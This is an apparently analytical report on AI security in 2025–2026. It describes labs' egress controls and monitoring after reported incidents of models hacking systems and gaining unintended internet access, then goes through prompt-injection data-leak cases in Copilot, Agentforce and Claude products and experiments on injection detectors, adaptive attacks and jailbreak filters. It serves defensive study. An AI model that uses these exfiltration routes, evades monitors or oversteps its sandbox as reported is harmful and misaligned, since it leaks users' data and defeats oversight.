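The strictest output restrictions of 2026 apply to models still in development, inside the companies' own research systems. In December 2025, OpenAI listed egress controls among its planned protections for models with stronger hacking skills, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. The restrictions became much stricter after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026.

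OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. It also paused some training for two weeks. It now requires stronger sandboxes for programs that run model-written code, and it designed new network barriers so that one compromised program cannot by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. In a separate notice that month, OpenAI listed restricted network and tool access and stronger protection of model weights among its measures for its Astra model.

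The same August post describes a large increase in monitoring. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which search the model's actions and reasoning for data theft, among other things. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as a requirement, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it covers.

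Such a monitor is weaker than an action gate in that a harmful tool call may run before anyone sees the alert. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI has also used a monitor that can pause a long session until the user has reviewed it. The company replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, and the new controls caught far more of the bad actions than before. That is encouraging, but replaying known failures cannot show how the controls would handle new kinds of failure.

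In September a research model again gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended, and the company suspended its main training for almost two weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI announced offline environments for training and testing its most advanced models in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now use a stored copy of the web. The isolation is incomplete because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

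The stored copy makes this an unusually clear case of a company restricting outputs while leaving most inputs in place. The models can still read pages that strangers wrote, including any hostile instructions in them, but they can no longer send a request to the live site. (The change does affect inputs in one way, because an attacker can't add a page to a copy that already exists.)

OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new barriers, a test that used hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by patching several open-source projects and building new systems to detect covert channels. One of those projects was gVisor, which Anthropic had praised in May for holding up well. Anthropic's advice to prefer widely used components over home-made ones may still be sound, but those components need continued testing as models get better at finding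 flaws.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release, and places containment in sandboxes at the research stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, added by November, that is connected to every research workload that runs a model. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. This is a blunt output control because it cuts off useful output along with harmful output.

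Anthropic made a similar change on a smaller scale. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, reports cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, with minimal effect in the outside world. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has cut live web access for internal evaluations.

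These changes do not remove web access from customers' agents. OpenAI stresses that its research settings differ from its products, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. A laboratory can replace the live web with a stored copy during training, but a customer's agent needs the live site to book a flight.

### Slowing the theft of model weights

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for Claude Opus 4. Its report on them includes an early output-side control that is unrelated to agents reading hostile mail. The control limits outgoing bandwidth from the systems that hold the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

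The control works because the weights of a large model take up so much space:

time = size / rate

Copying out one terabyte at one megabyte per second takes about 11.6 days, during which staff have a chance to notice. At ten megabytes per second, it takes about 28 hours. These figures are illustrative and are not Anthropic's actual limits. A thief could also use several connections at once, so the limit has to apply to the combined traffic.

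The same formula shows how a rate limit and a fast response work together. The amount of data that escapes before someone stops the transfer is the rate multiplied by the response time. At one megabyte per second, 35 megabytes can escape in 35 seconds. In an hour, which is about the total of OpenAI's two 30-minute periods, 3.6 gigabytes can escape, or less than 0.4% of the terabyte.

Users' secrets are far smaller than model weights. At that rate, a one-kilobyte file of passwords can be sent out in a thousandth of a second, before anyone could respond. Bandwidth limits can therefore protect a developer's most valuable asset well while barely protecting the data in a customer's inbox. A company that reports strong egress controls on its weights may have done little to control egress from its products.

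### What silence in a document shows

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls among its protections for unreleased weights. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so a reader can't treat a missing item as a missing control. A company may leave out a control because it doesn't have it, considers it routine, or thinks a description would help attackers. An omission is more informative when the document covers the subject closely and the company had good reason to mention the control. For example, an engineering article on network containment that never mentioned name lookups would be more worrying than a governance framework with the same omission.

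Independent reviews of developers' safeguards often focus on risks other than data leaks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* maps five practices: filtering training data, later training, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and testing before release. It has no separate category for egress, but it is about people who use models to build weapons or attack computers, and in many of those cases the danger is in the answer the user receives. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria for managing catastrophic risks, so a good score would not show that a company's mail assistant can't leak data.

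Developers do sometimes have gaps in their controls that they haven't disclosed. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. It had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers write a structured, evidence-based safety argument before they continue any frontier training run. Developers would have to state which controls the argument relies on, which could make such gaps easier to find.

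A control that a developer discloses may not be in use. Microsoft's destination rules are in preview, and Codex users can turn on the network access that OpenAI disables by default. Anthropic has published the code of its Claude Code sandbox, so outsiders can inspect it, but they can't learn from it how many users keep the sandbox switched on.

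## What reported data leaks show

Developers document which controls exist but seldom how they have failed. Much of the evidence of failures comes from security researchers, who attack a product, tell the company privately, and usually publish after it has fixed the flaw. Their reports can be used to test Willison's remark that vendors tend to fix leaks by blocking the route the data takes out.

The table lists eight flaws that companies fixed between May 2025 and November 2026. In each case, researchers showed that an agent product could leak private data after taking in material from a stranger. The cases are well documented but are not a random sample.

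| Case | Repaired by | Way in | Way out | Control present | Where the repair acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | May 2025 | Email | Web address in a reply | Injection classifier, link redaction | Unclear |
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce Agentforce) | September 2025 | Public web form | Image address | Allowlist of image sources | Exit |
| Superhuman AI | January 2026 | Email | Image address | Allowlist of image sources | Probably exit |
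| Claude Cowork | May 2026 | File in a shared folder | Upload to Anthropic's file service | Allowlist of domains | Exit |
| Claude web fetch | July 2026 | Web page | Addresses of fetched pages | Rule on which addresses the tool may open | Exit |
| SalesBleed (Salesforce Agentforce) | August 2026 | Public web form | Name lookups | Redaction of untrusted links | Exit |
| Copilot Cowork sandbox | August 2026 | Add-on file from the web | Helper service outside the sandbox | Sandbox without network access | Probably exit |
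| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | November 2026 | Email | Image address, link in a saved file, or code | Injection defences, sandbox | Probably exit |

"Probably exit" is an inference from where the fault lay or from how the company patched it.

### An instruction from the user

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee pasted a researcher's prompt into Claude Code, which sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The table omits this exercise because there was no product flaw to repair. This prompt's true success rate is probably between 80% and 99%, but the exercise can't show how often other prompts would work or how many employees would paste them.

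Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier had nothing anomalous to detect, and Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. In the company's view, only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped the leak. An egress control would have blocked the request whatever the user wanted, and a limit on file access would have kept the agent from reading the credentials.

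After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### Data sent to an approved domain

Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include the domain of Anthropic's programming interface, because the product can't work without it. But that interface also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which the security company PromptArmor published two days after the product's launch in January 2026, showed how a document with hidden instructions led Claude to upload a user's confidential files to an attacker's account. The product never asked the user to approve anything.

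The network control worked as designed and allowed the request because the destination was on the allowlist. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now regards each entry as permission to use everything the domain offers.

To fix the flaw, Anthropic put a proxy (a program that relays traffic) inside Cowork's virtual machine. The proxy passes requests to Anthropic's interface only if they carry the session's own credentials, so a request with someone else's key fails. It also blocks request settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material themselves. Anthropic could not do the credential check on its servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer's program.

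This repair does not prevent the injection. A hostile document could still make the model damage files in the shared folder, and the proxy's new check covers only one domain on the list.

Anthropic knew about this way of leaking data before it launched Cowork. The researcher Johann Rehberger had described it in the company's chat product in 2025 (Embrace The Red, *Claude Pirate*). According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem. When Cowork came out, the company advised users to watch for suspicious actions and to keep sensitive files away from the agent. A stronger model would not have been enough to prevent the leak. PromptArmor's main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in a separate test it also extracted customer records through Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better.

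### The same way in, a new way out

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and files. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions, and the victim did not have to click anything. When Copilot later retrieved the email, the instructions could make it put private data into a web address (Willison, 2025). Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack evaded both an input control, Microsoft's injection classifier, and an output control, its redaction of links. Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, told Microsoft in January 2025, and the patch was complete in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Since both controls had failed, Microsoft could have strengthened either or both.

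A year later, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, reported three more ways to leak data from Copilot without the user clicking anything (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). All three began with an email, as EchoLeak had, but each sent the data out by a different route. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the routes as an image that Microsoft's Bing service fetched, a link in a document that Copilot had saved, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox meant to have no network access. Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of the three attacks.

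Microsoft patched the three routes out on different dates between September and November 2026. A reliable fix to the route in would have closed all three at once, so the patches probably acted on the routes out. But the researchers said the underlying weakness was that Copilot could not reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and that the industry had made too little progress on this since EchoLeak.

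Salesforce had a similar problem with Agentforce, its agents for handling customer records. Organizations that use Salesforce can put a form on a public website, and whatever a visitor types goes into their records, where an agent may read it. In the ForcedLeak case of 2025, text from such a form made the agent add an image whose URL contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce had an allowlist of image sources, but one domain on it had expired, and researchers from Noma Security bought it. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and added Trusted URLs, which stops the agent from producing links to unapproved domains.

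Less than a year later, researchers at Zenity Labs got around Trusted URLs with an attack called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack came in through the same kind of form and sent data out through name lookups. Salesforce fixed the gap in its link redaction on 18 August 2026. The form itself would have been hard to close because its purpose is to collect text from strangers.

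Counting the routes through an agent shows why this keeps happening:

routes = ways in × ways out

An agent with five input channels and eight output channels has 40 possible routes for a data leak. Completely closing one output removes five routes, while closing one input removes eight. But the agent may need that input to do its job, as a mail assistant needs to read mail. Companies therefore tend to close the output that a researcher has used, and the next researcher looks for another.

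Rehberger's report, PromptArmor's report and Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* all describe data leaving through Anthropic's file service. The hostile text arrived through a link that opened Claude in the Oasis case and from a document in PromptArmor's. Blocking uploads to strangers' accounts can sometimes be more practical than trying to screen every input, because a company doesn't have to anticipate how the next instruction will arrive.

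### Permissions that looked harmless

Claude's chat product can fetch web pages and draw on memories of a user's past conversations. To stop attackers from having it write those memories into a web address, Anthropic let it open only addresses that the user had typed, addresses that a search had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Willison (2026) reports that the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in the last permission. Claude could not compose an address, but it could still reveal information by choosing among links that an attacker had prepared. Paul used this gap to obtain a user's name, home city and employer.

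Anthropic's fix was to stop the tool from following links it finds on fetched pages. This limits the tool's use for research, which ordinarily involves following links. The blogger dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, accepts that the fix closed this channel but argues that the underlying problem remains, because even a request that only reads a page sends information out.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that works across a company's mail, chats and files, normally asks the user before it sends a message, but its action gate made an exception for messages to the user's own account. These messages could contain images from outside servers, which the user's mail or chat program would request when the user opened the message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reports that the image addresses could contain download links that worked for anyone who had them.

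The attack succeeded in all five trials. This is a small sample, since a method that worked only 60% of the time would still succeed in all five about 8% of the time. But the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.7, for which Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for single attacks on a benchmark. The two results are compatible because a benchmark averages over many attacks, while PromptArmor demonstrated one that works. Opus 4.7 also searched for recent documents more thoroughly than the default setting did, so it leaked more of them.

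PromptArmor published this as a design risk rather than a bug to be patched, so it isn't in the table. It mainly advised administrators to restrict what the agent's users can access. Administrators can also block downloads of sensitive files, but this prevents employees from downloading, printing or syncing them too.

The Copilot Cowork case in the table involves a separate flaw. The product ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to have no access to untrusted servers, but a helper service outside the sandbox could make requests on behalf of code inside it. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* also reports that pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn but not the programs it had started in the background. Microsoft confirmed in August 2026 that it had mitigated the flaw.

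### Where the repairs acted

Four of the eight repairs clearly acted on the exit: those for ForcedLeak, Claude Cowork, Claude web fetch and SalesBleed. The ReLeak repair probably did too, for the reason given above, as did the repair to the Copilot Cowork sandbox, since the fault was in its network restriction. Superhuman, an email app, issued a fix after its assistant leaked messages through an image address. Willison traces that leak to a rule that allowed images from a Google domain, which also hosts forms that anyone can use to collect data. The EchoLeak repair may have acted on the exit or elsewhere. Between four and eight of the repairs therefore acted on the exit, and none clearly acted only on the input or the model.

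This supports Willison's remark and is evidence against the idea that companies ignore outputs. In all eight cases, the product already had some output-side control when researchers attacked it, but the control had gaps. Some controls allowed requests to destinations that outsiders could also use, such as Google's forms or Anthropic's file service. Others checked only the agent's own traffic, so they missed requests made by a trusted service, such as Bing or the helper outside Microsoft's sandbox.

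Companies sometimes fix the input side. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project folder's contents take effect before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to process the folder's settings only after the user agrees. In the Oasis case, CPO Magazine reports that Anthropic had dealt with the injection flaw before the researchers published, but was still working on the other two flaws, one of which let data out.

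In these exceptions, the entry point was a specific software fault. The Claude Code flaws did not depend on fooling a model, and programmers can change a feature that lets a link silently fill in a prompt. An email or a web page is harder to deal with because the agent has to read it to do its job. Companies may therefore fix whichever end has an ordinary bug, and in leaks that begin with ordinary content, that is usually the route by which data leaves.

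Vendors did not patch exits especially quickly. EchoLeak took about four months from report to patch, SalesBleed about two, and the Copilot Cowork sandbox eight weeks. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft took four to seven weeks to patch the sandbox and about 12 to 16 weeks to patch the other two exits. Some of that time went on correspondence, as when Microsoft asked PromptArmor for more information a month after receiving its sandbox report. Even so, closing an exit in a large product seems to take more work than adding an entry to a list.

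Dedicated isolation products can have the same weakness. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that researchers found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for isolating code. Smalley writes that the flaw could let data out despite the tool's network allowlist, and that Vercel did not yet know how to patch it.

### What the reports leave out

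A leak can be reported only if the model followed a hostile instruction and had an open channel for sending data out. The reports leave out attacks that the model ignored or that a filter or closed network stopped, so they can't be used to estimate how often models obey hostile text or how often such channels are open.

Researchers also report what they can demonstrate, and how much they report depends on how hard they look. In August 2025 Rehberger published about one flaw a day across many AI tools, so the number of reports that month reflects his publishing schedule as much as the products' security. Several of the other researchers sell security services, which gives them a reason to pick well-known products and dramatic results. Microsoft's assistants attract particular attention. Besides the cases above, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a leak that needed a single click, and TechRadar's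 *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers another, called CoSnitch. Microsoft has dealt with both.

Severity scores would be an unreliable way to weight the cases. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

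The evidence on repairs is also biased toward output controls. When a company blocks a route through which data leaked, it can cite that as the fix for a particular report. Retraining a model or updating a classifier may help against thousands of attacks without being tied to any one of them, so a list of repairs could greatly understate the work done on inputs and models.

Choosing only repaired cases adds to this bias, because some companies respond to a report without changing the route by which data leaves. When Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor leak a secret, Cursor called it a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content, which is advice about inputs. According to Willison, Google classed one reported leak in Antigravity, its coding product, as intended behaviour. Google also listed data theft through injection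 among the product's known issues and said it was working on a fix. Antigravity's browser had an allowlist, but by default it included a site where anyone can record incoming requests.

Companies also find flaws they don't announce. Anthropic declined to pay Paul a reward, saying it had already identified the web-fetch problem internally. Without his article, outsiders might never have heard of it.

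Most of these reports describe demonstrations rather than thefts. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no real attacks using ReLeak. The reliability of such statements depends on how well leaks can be detected. If 100 leaks went to unfamiliar servers and 100 went through approved services, and companies noticed half of the first group but one in 20 of the second, they would know of 50 leaks to unfamiliar servers and five through approved services, and might conclude that approved services were fairly safe. The Cowork leak would have been easy to miss because, on Anthropic's servers, the stolen files would have looked like any other customer's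 upload.

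## Experiments on filters that read prompts and replies

Unlike reports of leaks, experiments can show how often a filter works, because the testers count every attempt. The results depend heavily on the filter's job. Filters that look for injections in the text an agent reads have done badly against attackers who adapt to them, but those that check a chatbot's answers for dangerous content now take little compute and are hard to get past.

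### How an injection detector decides

An injection detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of hostile and ordinary text. It scores how much a piece of text, such as an email or a tool result, resembles an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the surrounding software blocks the text; otherwise, the agent reads it.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. False alarms are a bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent reads many texts in one task. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts and a task involves 20 tool results. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Raising the threshold so that the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless texts would cut that chance to about 2%, but more attacks would get through.

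In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured both sides of this trade-off for four detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office tasks with simulated tools. The table shows their results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
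| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but it cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by about half. PromptGuard had almost no effect on the agent's work but stopped very few attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more protective detectors would keep their advantage if they were tuned to an acceptable number of false alarms.

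In some tests, the Protect AI detector also misclassified the secret itself as an attack and removed it, so the attacker had nothing to steal. The testers excluded these cases when they calculated the detector's success rates.

A detector can score well on a standard benchmark and still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite Attention Tracker, which had a perfect score on one common measure, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless text. It missed 69% of the attacks in a different collection, and a very simple adaptive attack got past it every time.

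### Training the model to ignore injections

Developers can also train the model itself on tasks in which the outside text contains hostile instructions, along with correct responses that ignore them. This training needs no extra software when the agent runs. But the model learns a tendency from examples, and an attacker can look for text the examples did not cover.

MetaSecAlign's makers report that the model, a version of Meta's Llama with this training, let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised that to 96% with adaptive attacks. They point out that image-recognition researchers had already found, years earlier, that training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection and that meaningful robustness came only from generating new attacks during training.

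### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The study tested twelve published defences, including MetaSecAlign and the four detectors. Its researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Some of the defences protect against injection and others against jailbreaks, and the original papers for most of them reported attack success near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and let it adapt. Automated attackers proposed a text, observed the result and revised the text, in one version up to 800 times per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

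Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The rate was above 95% for all three that add instructions to the prompt, including Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, and between 96% and 100% for the three that rely on training. In one test of MELON, which runs the model twice and compares the tool calls, attackers succeeded 76% of the time at first and 95% once they learned how it worked. On 29 scenarios that both people and an automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on each. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%.

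These attackers had advantages that a stranger sending an email usually lacks. The automated search received the detector's score after each attempt, and human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. A real attacker could recover some of that feedback by practising on their own copy of the product. The results therefore show what a determined attacker can achieve, not how many everyday attacks succeed.

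The defences sometimes made attacks harder. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search's first success typically took 13 attempts without a detector and 46 with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues therefore regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks. The competition's percentages are harder to interpret. For five of the six models in the PromptGuard challenge, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector than without it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers. Participants differed in skill and effort, and some may have resubmitted texts they knew would work.

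Almost all of the twelve defenses judge text or change how the model responds to it. MELON is the only one that examines tool calls, and none restricts where data can go. The researchers left out systems that fix an agent's plan before it reads outside text, because attacks against such systems were certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

### Why repeated attempts matter

The success rate for single attempts is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. Prompt injections against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of attacks with ten attempts and 63.0% of those with a hundred. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the model still did better than its competitors, whose rates reached 92%.

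If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.047, this gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially at a hundred, so the attempts were correlated. When one attempt failed, the next was more likely to fail too.

All three figures fit a simple model in which 63% of the test cases were breakable, with a 7.5% chance of success on each attempt, and the other 37% always held. This model gives overall rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Three figures are too few to confirm a model with two adjustable numbers, and other explanations are possible, such as attackers repeating similar ideas. Whether some cases really are unbreakable matters for defenders, because if they are, an attacker gains almost nothing from further attempts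 after the first hundred, but if they are only harder to break, the success rate keeps rising.

Claude Opus 4.7's rates, about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after a hundred, come from a different test, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, so they are not evidence of a tenfold improvement. The Decoder attributes the Opus 4.5 rates to a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, but Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to a test of coding agents. The 0.1% is also too coarsely rounded to determine from it whether the attempts were correlated. If they were independent, a true rate of 0.05% would give about 5% after a hundred attempts, and 0.15% would give 14%.

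The agent's task can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

Newer models do much better. TechFeed reports that Anthropic moved to a new benchmark because its models had almost reached the limit of the old one. The new benchmark, developed with Gray Swan and two government institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks selected because they work widely. Claude Opus 4.8 let through 0.5% of attacks limited to one attempt and 5.5% of those allowed fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, released in the summer of 2026, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and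 Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test of browser agents, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is a striking result from a modest number of scenarios. Even if they were a random sample of what browser agents meet, up to about 2% of such situations could still be vulnerable. And even at a 0.2% success rate, an attacker who tried 10,000 different assistants once each would expect about 20 successes.

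Developers are difficult to compare on this point. VentureBeat found in 2026 that Anthropic published results for several kinds of agent and for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, and Google gave no injection score for its Gemini 3 models.

### Filters for dangerous answers

The claim that defenders neglect outputs looks weakest when people might ask a chatbot for dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon. The harm is in the reply, so developers have a strong reason to check it.

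In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one filter on the prompt and another on the reply. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it. The permitted kinds matter as much as the forbidden ones, because they train the filters to let ordinary chemistry questions through.

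The prompt filter catches requests for forbidden information. It also helps protect the reply filter by catching attempts to set up a code that would make the reply unreadable without the prompt. The reply filter catches dangerous content even when the request looked innocent. In training, every partial reply has the same label as the complete one, so the filter learns to predict whether the complete reply will be dangerous. It updates its score with each token and stops the reply as soon as the score crosses the threshold.

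Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype filter, meaning a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. One report appeared to succeed at first because a fault in the surrounding software delivered up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the reply. The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

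Sharma and colleagues then tested how much each filter contributed, using a sample of prompts from the contest. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with the prompt filter added, and 0.5% with both filters. The prompt filter stopped more attacks, but the reply filter stopped three-quarters of those that got past it. The reply filter might have accounted for more of the reduction if it had been added first.

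In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, an improved version reduced successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It was also practical to run, refusing an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and adding 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### One classifier for the prompt and the reply

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that separate filters shared a weakness. Attackers could spread a request across a long prompt so that no single part looked dangerous. They could also get the model to reply in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt. Disguises like these make the model less capable. In two examples, its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the size of the loss varied, so an attacker could hope to find a disguise that weakened the model less.

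The researchers replaced the separate prompt and reply filters with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it. The filter needed the input to judge a reply properly, just as some action gates need the user's request to judge a tool call.

The table compares the old design with three newer ones. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

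| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as the separate filters. That difference alone is weak evidence, because only two weaknesses were found and a result at least this favourable would occur about a quarter of the time if the two designs were equally vulnerable. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which makes a real improvement more likely. The comparison is not exact, because the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

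The savings in cost are much clearer. The last design starts with a probe, a simple calculation on activity that the model produces anyway while writing its reply. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it only passes cases to the second stage and never refuses them. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them catches more than either does alone.

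In a month of live traffic, the final system would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% in 2025. Most of the improvement seems to have come before the redesign, since the separate filters in the 2026 comparison already refused only 0.073%. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage version without the probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

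Reply filtering is therefore a well-developed output-side control, with years of testing, published error rates and low running costs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an arrangement at OpenAI similar to Anthropic's, in which a fast classifier detects sensitive topics and passes them to a more expensive one. Stricter filters still raise more false alarms, however. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, knowing that they would block some harmless work.

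### Private data in harmless words

Filters' success at catching dangerous answers doesn't carry over to catching an agent's leaks of private data. A filter can learn to recognise instructions for a chemical weapon from the text because they are dangerous whoever reads them, whereas private data becomes a leak only when it reaches the wrong person.

Suppose an assistant writes, "We have offered 4.2 million and could go to 4.6." The user may well want that sentence to go to their lawyer, but not to the other side. A filter that reads only the sentence gives it the same score in both cases, so it must block both messages or allow both. If one of 1,000 similarly worded confidential messages has the wrong recipient, no threshold will separate it from the rest.

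Developers can write filters for secrets with a recognisable form, such as passwords and card numbers. But a sales forecast or a customer's illness can appear in ordinary prose, and the same fact may be public at one company and secret at another. No general constitution could list such facts as it can list restricted chemicals.

Giving a classifier the whole exchange helps a little. If the user asked the assistant to write to a lawyer, the classifier could detect that the message is addressed to someone else. To do this, it must compare the address with the user's request, which makes it an action gate for a tool call. An ordinary reply filter would not receive an emailed message, just as the reply checks in Lan and colleagues' experiment missed data that left by another route.

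Someone seeking help with a weapon must also get past the filter more often than a data thief. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon. If a project had ten steps and the attacker had an independent 60% chance of a full answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so a filter that misses more than half of individual requests could still be valuable against such an attacker. A data thief may need only one short message to get through, and each further attempt improves the thief's odds.

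## Experiments on controls over actions and data flows

Three research systems, Progent, CaMeL and FIDES, put an action gate between the model and its tools. In each, ordinary software applies fixed rules to every tool call, so an attacker who has manipulated the model still has to get past rules that no wording can change.

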